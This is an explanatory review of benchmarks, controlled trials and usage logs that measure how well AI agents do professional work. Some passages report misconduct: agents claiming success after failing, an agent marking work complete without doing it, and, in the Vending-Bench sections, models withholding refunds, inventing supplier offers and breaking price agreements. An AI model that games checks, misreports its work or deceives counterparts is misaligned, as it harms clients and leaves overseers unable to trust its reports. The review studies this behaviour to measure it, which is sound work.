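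Removing the task also makes the average harder to interpret. If Epoch drops each task once an agent can do it well enough, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents fail. The average could then stay near 65% for years while Epoch hands more of its work to agents. A count of removed tasks would measure automation better, and Hong and colleagues report one removed task so far.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

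These tests come from one small research organisation, and 11 tasks are too few to compare models closely. But Epoch knows what it needs from each task and would benefit from delegating it, so whether it uses the result is stronger evidence about that task than an outside benchmark score.

### What a checklist leaves out

The main advantage of a rubric is that it makes marking cheap. Marking a full run of JobBench cost $38 to $46 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. When Li and colleagues switched to Grok 4.1 Fast, it cost $1.50 to $2, and the scores were within 0.7% of the original ones. At that price, they could compare 36 combinations of model and harness, and anyone with the same rubric and judge can repeat the marking. But agreement between two automated judges doesn't guarantee that an expert would agree with either.

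Designing tasks around a rubric also affects which tasks a benchmark contains. Agents' Last Exam accepts tasks that ask for a copy of an existing game but not tasks that ask for an original design, so it tests whether agents can reach a known result but not whether they can decide what is worth making. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents between them met more than 90% of its rubric. This removes impossible requirements, such as those based on an error in the answer key, but also tasks with many legitimate requirements that no agent could yet meet.

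Checklist writers can give a serious fault its proper weight if they anticipate it. On Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. The rule covers errors it doesn't list, but the judge still has to recognise them. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK.

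Other faults are harder to anticipate. A reasonable rubric for the pilot experiment might have required the report to give the number of runs, describe the method and state the main finding, and GPT-6 Astra's report could have met all three requirements. To catch the mistake, the rubric's writer would have had to predict that an agent would set the token limit too low and then misread the result, or require more broadly that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Checking such a broad requirement takes much of the judgment that a rubric is meant to replace.

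Agents may also learn to satisfy the judge instead of the client. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an automated judge will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and no experiment has measured how much this tendency raises Astra's scores. If the impression is right, Astra's scores on rubrics graded by an automated judge would overstate how useful its work is to a client.

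## Simulated workplaces and repeated runs

Most of the professional tasks described so far produce a file that someone can mark. Much office work instead involves changing shared records or depending on other people, such as rebooking a flight, moving a meeting or asking a colleague for a figure. An untested agent's mistakes on an airline's real bookings could harm customers, so researchers build artificial companies, shops and customers to test agents safely.

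Researchers can also reset a simulation to its starting state after every run. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), for example, has 555 tasks set in invented businesses whose customer records can be reset. Every agent starts with the same records and policies and can attempt the same task many times.

### TheAgentCompany

A team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany, an early simulated workplace, in December 2024. It models a small software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. The agent acts as an employee, and the benchmark has 175 tasks in programming, project management, data analysis, human resources, finance and administration. The agent can message colleagues played by a language model. Each colleague has a written profile, which includes any facts the agent may need to ask them for.

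Each task has checkpoints, such as finding the right person or saving a file in the right folder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model when the benchmark launched, completed 24% of the tasks in full and scored 34.4% with partial credit. It did better at programming and project management than at administration and finance, which many people would find easier.

Several failures had little to do with professional skill. Agents got stuck on a pop-up window that a person would have closed. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Another could not find the colleague it needed in the chat program, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The models behind these agents are now two years old, but agents in later simulations have also stopped early and treated the job as done.

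### An average of 90% and eight attempts in a row

Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published tau-bench in 2024. It simulates only a customer-service desk, for a shop or an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. An airline customer might ask to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left.

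A service desk handles the same kinds of request every day, so Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, the chance of success on all k attempts. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

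Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 90% of attempts. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%.

A company considering either agent needs to know which kind it has. A trial of agent B would reveal the type of request it can't handle, and the company could send those requests to a person and leave the rest to the agent. A trial of agent A would reveal no type of request to avoid, so the company would have to check every refund. If the company could detect and undo a failure, a second attempt would cut agent A's failure rate from 10% to 1%, but agent B would fail the same requests again.

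Agents complete some tasks reliably and others only on some attempts. When τ-bench was released, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at its retail tasks, but its pass^8, the share of tasks completed in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some requests reliably. METR found a similar mix of reliable and inconsistent performance in GPT-5's results on longer technical tasks.

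Some inconsistency comes from the simulated customer, which words its requests differently each time. A wrong answer key also makes it look as if the agent can never handle a request. Princeton HAL's *Provider*, a page of test results for Google's models, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned-up version. A more accurate model is not necessarily more consistent. On the cleaned-up tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 13 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their consistency scores were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.75.

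### AutomationBench

Each tau-bench task takes place within one company system, but office workers often have to move information between several, such as an inbox, a spreadsheet and a sales database. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a test of this work from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. The test simulates 47 applications and has tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent gets one instruction and can't ask questions. It uses one tool to search for the commands each application accepts and another to run them.

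Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one of the sales tasks. The agent learns that the company has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". It has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. The sales database contains three customers with similar names. The deal is worth €120,000, or $156,000 at the newer of two exchange rates listed in a spreadsheet. Another sheet lists the customer first as mid-market and later as enterprise. The routing policy, which is in an email, requires an extra notice if the customer has an urgent support case open. The customer does have one, but it is filed under the parent company.

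When the agent stops, a program makes six checks on the simulated company's records. The correct deal must be marked as won, and the executive and support teams must each have an email with the right details. The other three checks make sure that no email about the deal went to any of three wrong teams, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone. The agent must satisfy all six checks to pass, and its own account of what it did doesn't count.

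That last rule matters because agents often reported success after failing. At launch in April 2026, Claude Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Agents also gave up searching too early, or processed only some items on a list and summarised the work as if they had processed them all.

When the benchmark launched, the best score was 9.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7. Scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans designed the tasks to be hard. They started from workflows that users of Zapier's own agents had complained about, used language models to turn them into invented tasks, and made the easy ones harder. On a separate set of plain tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

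By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times. Newer models have since appeared on the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Neon leads in four of the six business areas, with 68% in both marketing and operations. The best score in human resources is only 43.3%, from GPT-6.2 Astra. The area scores use each model's best setting for that area, so they slightly overstate performance.

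Safety filters complicate the comparison. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 blocked steps so often that Claude Opus 5 had to do part of the work on about 40% of the tasks. Fable 5.2 also ran with substitute models available, so another model may have done some of the work behind its score.

A more lenient scoring rule gives much higher numbers. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses Zapier's private tasks but reports the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any of the task's prohibitions. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.8%, or 94% if broken prohibitions are ignored. The 53.9% figure is more relevant to a business that needs the Meridian deal handled correctly from start to finish.

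A single pass-or-fail result based only on the final records can't distinguish an agent that recovered from a login error from one that never had the error. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) therefore scores abilities such as error recovery separately.

Readers also can't tell agent A from agent B by the AutomationBench score. Shepard and Salimans report that a model's total typically varies by less than one percentage point between runs. But on Zapier's 657 private tasks, an agent with an independent 10% chance of passing each task would have a total that typically moved by only about one point, even though it passed a largely different set of tasks each time.

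The finding that Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved is hard to interpret for the same reason. Shepard and Salimans conclude that the two models are good at different tasks, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. Running Opus twice on the same tasks would show how much, since any difference between the two runs would be due to chance.

### A whole firm of agents

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulated company staffed entirely by agents. The company sells electronic accessories such as phone chargers on an online marketplace. Each agent has a permanent role, such as supply, advertising, quality or finance, and can email or message the others. Every simulated week, the agents study the company's data and propose decisions, which the chief executive, also an agent, approves or rejects. Approved decisions take effect the following week.

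The market outside the firm is a set of explicit rules. Simulated customers search for products, see a ranked page of results, and may click and buy. Rival sellers change their prices and advertising in response to their own sales. Zeng and colleagues compared the market's behaviour with published research. For example, when they cut a product's price by 20% for four weeks, sales rose by 71% and stayed 31% above normal for the next four weeks, because recent sales had improved the product's search ranking. They have not yet checked whether such results hold in markets generated differently.

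To test how the firm handles trouble, they created ten situations, each with a correct response, and ran each one twice for eight weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol powered all the agents. The firm took the right action in 11 of the 20 runs. It got three situations right both times, five right once and two wrong both times, so its average was 55% and its pass^2 was 30%. If each run had independently had a 55% chance of success, pass^2 would also have been about 30%. Ten situations are too few to establish a pattern, but the result looks more like agent A than agent B.

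One of the three consistent successes was partly luck. Demand had fallen for the season, and the correct response was to leave prices and advertising alone. The firm did so, but only because its agents were deadlocked. In another situation, the firm faced four urgent problems at once and, in both runs, dealt with the most conspicuous one instead of the one that would grow.

The agents sometimes solved problems by messaging each other. The supply agent noticed that six products were off sale even though they were in stock. It had no authority to relist them, so it wrote to the demand agent, which relisted them. In another case, the supply agent asked the demand agent to pause 19 listings for products that had sold out. The demand agent sent detailed replies full of data and marked the task complete but never paused the listings, so someone reading only the messages would have thought the problem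 was solved.

The agents also depended on instructions about strategy. Zeng and colleagues ran the firm twice for 26 weeks from the same starting point, and in one run they told three of the agents to accept early advertising losses to gain later sales. In that run, the firm spent about $1,700 on advertising and made $1,913 in gross profit after advertising costs. Without the instruction, it spent about $50 and lost $7. The difference is large, but one pair of runs can't show how reliable the effect is. The agents found some smaller improvements on their own. One agent rewrote a charger's title to match searches that led to purchases, and weekly sales rose from 91 units to 189.

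### Damage that builds up in documents

In a simulated company, a program can check whether an agent updated the right record. Checking a long document after many edits is harder, because each edit could have many acceptable results. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using edits that can be reversed. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, appeared in April 2026 and covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

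One of its documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it gets those files and must merge them back into one ledger in date order. Any difference between the merged ledger and the original is an error the model introduced. Laban and colleagues chain ten of these round trips together, making 20 interactions.

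A program compares the meaning of each final document with that of the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. Because important details count for more, a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The three best lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. The table shows the average score for five models after 2, 10 and 20 interactions. The last column gives the share of workflows with at least one large failure (a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip).

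| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | Workflows with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

Most of the damage to documents came from a few large failures, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these failures accounted for about 86% of the loss and occurred in only 38% of workflows. The affected documents must have lost roughly 40 points each, while most of the others were nearly intact. Finding the first few edits perfect would therefore have revealed little about the next one. Short tests can also hide differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16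 points apart after 20.

The damage depended heavily on the type of document. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in 11 of the 52 fields, and Python code was the only field in which most models reached that score. Longer documents were also damaged more. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the edited files, which gave them many chances to alter something by accident. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four models a simple harness that let them read and write files and run code. All four did slightly worse with it, with GPT-5.4, for example, falling from 71.5% to 68.3%. Laban and colleagues point out that the harness was basic, so a well-developed coding agent might do better.

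The round trips don't closely resemble office work, since few people ask for ten changes and have each one undone. The method could also miss errors. If a model put an expense in the wrong category when splitting the ledger, the mistake would disappear when it merged the files again. The 25% figure suggests that damage can accumulate unnoticed, but it isn't a reliable forecast for a particular job.

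The figure is also for models from early 2026. Scores for OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so the models of November 2026 may do considerably less damage.

### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, measures whether an agent can run a business coherently over a long period. The agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent and some deliveries arrive late, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the average final balance over five runs.

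No single step is difficult, but the agent has to keep track of orders, prices and promises for months. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about ten for a tau-bench task, according to Andon Labs' slides, published by AI Engineer (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 lost money because it trusted suppliers too much. It paid one that had gone out of business, before receiving an order specification, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

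Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 in early 2026. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182, according to Inc. Russia. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times the record.

The final balance measures business judgment as well as coherence, and bad conduct can also raise it. Opus 5 never lied directly to customers in its record-setting runs, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed.

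Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents manage neighbouring vending machines and email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). In the latest round, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink, then immediately charged $2.14. When Opus 5 matched that price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus. Over six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also invented cheaper offers from other suppliers to bargain prices down.

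Newer models have not always behaved better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved less deceptively than earlier Claude models, but that Fable 5 moved back towards their deceptive behaviour.

The agents knew they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs treats these episodes as observations, not as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. An agent might act differently with real customers, such as those at the shop Andon Labs helped Anthropic run. But the episodes do show a weakness in Vending-Bench's scoring. It ranks agents only by the money they have left, so leaving a refund unpaid raises an agent's score. AutomationBench, by contrast, fails an agent for emailing the wrong team.

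## Controlled experiments comparing people, agents and both together

A benchmark score shows how often an agent succeeds, but not how much difference the agent makes to the people who use it. A programmer whose agent writes a patch in ten minutes could still lose time if the patch takes an hour to check. To measure the difference, researchers have to compare work done with the agent to the same kind of work done without it.

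In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which workers get the AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that researchers can then interpret a difference in results between the groups as an effect of the AI. Without random assignment, comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't can mislead, because keen users may be faster to begin with or have easier work. Laboratory trials give researchers more control, while field trials show how people behave in real workplaces.

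Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a field trial of a customer-service agent from 15 to 31 August 2024. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), 302 workers supervised the agent on the chats it could take and handled the rest themselves, while 345 others handled all their chats alone. The trial covered 680,676 chats. The second group also received chats of the kind the agent could take, so researchers can compare the two groups on the same kind of chat. This matters because the agent's chats may have been easier than the rest. Researchers can also check whether supervising an agent affects how well people handle their other chats.

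The trial compares a worker alone with a worker supervising an agent, so it can't show how the agent would do unsupervised. Pay may also have affected how closely people supervised it. Alibaba paid a quality bonus on chats the agent couldn't take but paid by volume for the others, which gave workers less reason to stop and correct a mediocre answer. Alibaba gave the agent to all the workers the day after the trial ended, so there was no comparison group for effects that take longer than 17 days to appear.

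### METR's developer trials

Much of the controlled evidence concerns programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between people could not explain the result.

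Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This error is a good reason for caution about AI companies' internal measures of research speed, such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and Anthropic's reports on its models, where they depend on staff opinion.

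Other trials had found large benefits. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. It also cites three field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks on average. Less experienced developers gained the most. METR's developers already knew their projects well, so they had less to learn from an assistant, and they may have had to correct code that didn't account for what they knew. The studies also measured different things, and developers can complete more tasks by choosing smaller ones.

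METR's result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, which are now well over a year old. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, as more developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
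|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much faster.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they had held tasks back. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

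Holding back even a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour. AI cuts the total time for all ten by 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit.

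METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the real speed-up.

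A re-analysis by an outside blogger, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives that view some support. It estimates a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, and the tasks developers withheld because they expected a large speed-up would probably have raised the average. Nobody timed those tasks, so the size of the increase is unknown.

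### One task, two models

METR considered several new designs. One would assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Another would give everyone the same task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of that second design. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

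This design avoids the previous trial's two main problems. Participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and nobody has to work without AI. But comparing two models can't show how much either one helps. If both slowed people down, Fable 5 could still look better because it slowed them down less. The 2025 trial could detect a slowdown because it included work done without AI.

The speed-up is also a ratio of times, so it doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. When progress slows towards the end of a session, a small lead in quality can look like a large saving of time. For example, if the Opus 4.6 group had found almost nothing new in its last three hours, the Fable 5 group would have needed only slightly better ideas to reach the same point hours earlier. The eight-hour limit counts only people's active time, so it leaves out time a model spends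 running while its user does something else.

The pilot used a single task, and a researcher can check the result by timing the script. In an update earlier that month, METR had found that agents' progress was clearest on work that a program can check, so the advantage might be smaller on a task like designing an experiment. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

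An accidental experiment with the same newer model gave a less impressive result. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, until 1 July. The order forced this switch, so it did not depend on each developer's preferences. Yining Hua, a researcher at Harvard, used the interruption to study how much work developers got merged. According to Pipeline Mag's AI-generated summary, *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), merge rates barely changed, and five model upgrades during 2026 did not reliably raise them either.

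The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 used in METR's pilot, so developers lost a smaller advantage. The number of patches merged also depends on how quickly maintainers review code, which a faster model doesn't speed up, so a developer could save an hour on every patch and still get the same number merged. And the interruption lasted less than three weeks, which left little time for a change in working speed to show up in finished work.

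Hua also found that adopting a coding agent raised the amount of work developers merged much more than a better model did. That comparison is weaker because developers choose when to start using an agent. Someone about to begin a busy project has more reason to adopt one, and would have merged more work anyway.

### The budget at which people overtake agents

An employer may also want to know whether to spend money on a person or on an agent working alone. METR (2026) proposed a measure for this in July, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an agent would improve a numerical score, such as a program's running time, by the same amount. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

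Let A(x) be the percentage improvement an agent achieves with x dollars, and let c be what a person costs for each 1% improvement. The expenditure horizon is the value of x, above zero, at which

A(x) = x / c

The definition assumes that agents do well at first and then slow down sooner than people do. If an agent improved the score more cheaply than people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

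METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what people cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

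The true time per record could be much higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over this person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours for the six records covered in the interviews.

METR then ran six agents, each with a different model, starting from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 graphics processors for its experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

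Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At $2,500 for each 1% improvement, that corresponds to about 1.3%, or roughly one second of training time. By the end of its run, the model had reached an improvement of about 1.5%. People would be expected to achieve about 4% with the full $10,000.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its harness used them wastefully. A better harness would make the agents cheaper to run but probably wouldn't change their horizons much. Agents found most of their improvements early and then nearly stopped improving, so their horizons depend mainly on how much they improved. An agent that stalls at 1.3% has a horizon of about $3,250, whether it spent $500 or $3,000 to get there.

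Running the same agent again might not help either. METR suggests that if an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run has fewer of them left to find, while people can move on to other kinds.

The assumed cost of human work matters much more:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

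Raising the assumed cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon more than 27 times as long and moves it from second place to first. The $14,400 figure also exceeds METR's limit for a single run, so it presumably depends on the assumption that the agent would have found little more with extra money. The horizons are less useful as prices than for distinguishing models that made real progress from those that made none.

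They also count changes by agents that the project would reject. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable ideas, Opus 4.8's gain was roughly 0.9% and GPT-5.5's was roughly 0.5%. People would deliver those gains for about $2,250 and $1,250.

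The maintainer rejected some changes because they fit the contest's exact target too closely. For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model when it had almost reached the required score, a trick that might fail after any small change to the program. It also tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings. But the maintainer praised one of its ideas, a faster way of loading the training data, which it found by measuring where each step lost time.

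METR chose a recent starting point to limit contamination, where agents reuse improvements they already know about. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named some from later records. None of the models METR questioned knew of any records after the 78th. But by then the program already included at least one improvement made by AI, so agents may have had fewer easy gains left to find.

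The speedrun also resembles only part of AI research. In a separate analysis of the contest, METR (2026) cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training one with more than 100 billion. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the $3,300 maximum comes from an older generation of models.

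These horizons are all for agents working alone. In theory, a person with an agent should do at least as well as either alone, because the person can leave the agent the work it does cheaply and take over when it gets stuck. But this requires people to tell correctly when the agent is helping, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial did not do.

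## Records of agents in everyday use

Companies that run coding agents can log each session, including what the user asked for, which tools the agent called and what the user typed next. These logs capture real work done in the user's own files and systems. They also avoid the main problem in METR's second developer trial, because nobody has to give up AI or submit tasks to a researcher. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026.

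People give an agent tasks they think it can handle, so the tasks in a log aren't a representative sample of a job. Their choices also change as agents improve. A user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up, so companies often use a language model as a classifier to read each session and label it a success or a failure. The companies also choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't check those results against the sessions.

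### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

The most detailed published records come from OpenAI's research staff, who include managers and people who build infrastructure. For its September 2026 study, OpenAI used an agent to classify tasks, grouped them by how long a person would probably have taken, and calculated the success rate in each group. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A crashed program is easier to identify than a mediocre research plan, so the rates may mostly describe work that is easy to check.

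Success generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for the human help recorded in the logs.

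OpenAI's November study reports that agents succeeded without help more often in October than in March. The rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The rates varied widely by type of work. The figures below are OpenAI's for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing inference code, plus two more from the same study. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports the study in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

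| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Part of the spread probably comes from measuring difficulty in hours. Watching a training run can take a person all afternoon, mainly because the run is long. Four hours of work on inference code may involve many more decisions, because the code has to run fast and work with a large existing system.

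The spread also makes the rise since March harder to interpret. If 30% of the agents' tasks were monitoring and 70% were inference code, they would succeed 41% of the time at the rates in the table. If the proportions were reversed, they would succeed 63% of the time without having improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

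The September study suggests that the mix of work changed. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Between January and August, output grew especially fast in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. High-level planning remained a tiny share. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more demanding tasks, which would have lowered the overall success rate. Running a fixed set of past requests on each new model would show how much of any change in the success rate came from better agents rather than easier work.

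One of OpenAI's measures that doesn't depend on a classifier is how often researchers posted in a main internal channel for technical support. They posted less often, and OpenAI found no sign that their questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because fewer people came. These changes fit the 72% success rate on technical questions, but they don't show that the agents' answers were as good as a colleague's.

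Some failures may be counted as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that reads only the original session will count such work as a success, even if a researcher finds the mistake a week later.

OpenAI's staff clearly value agents that often fail. Each day in October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI at list prices and ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days. Infobae describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. A researcher who runs several agents at once can discard the failures if they are quick to spot, so researchers may use agents heavily even if fewer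 than half of the attempts succeed. Heavy use is also weak evidence of how much time agents save, since the developers METR studied in 2025 thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

### An 80% time horizon of minutes

Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini Argon, but the chart covered only one period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses both companies' data to estimate 80% time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

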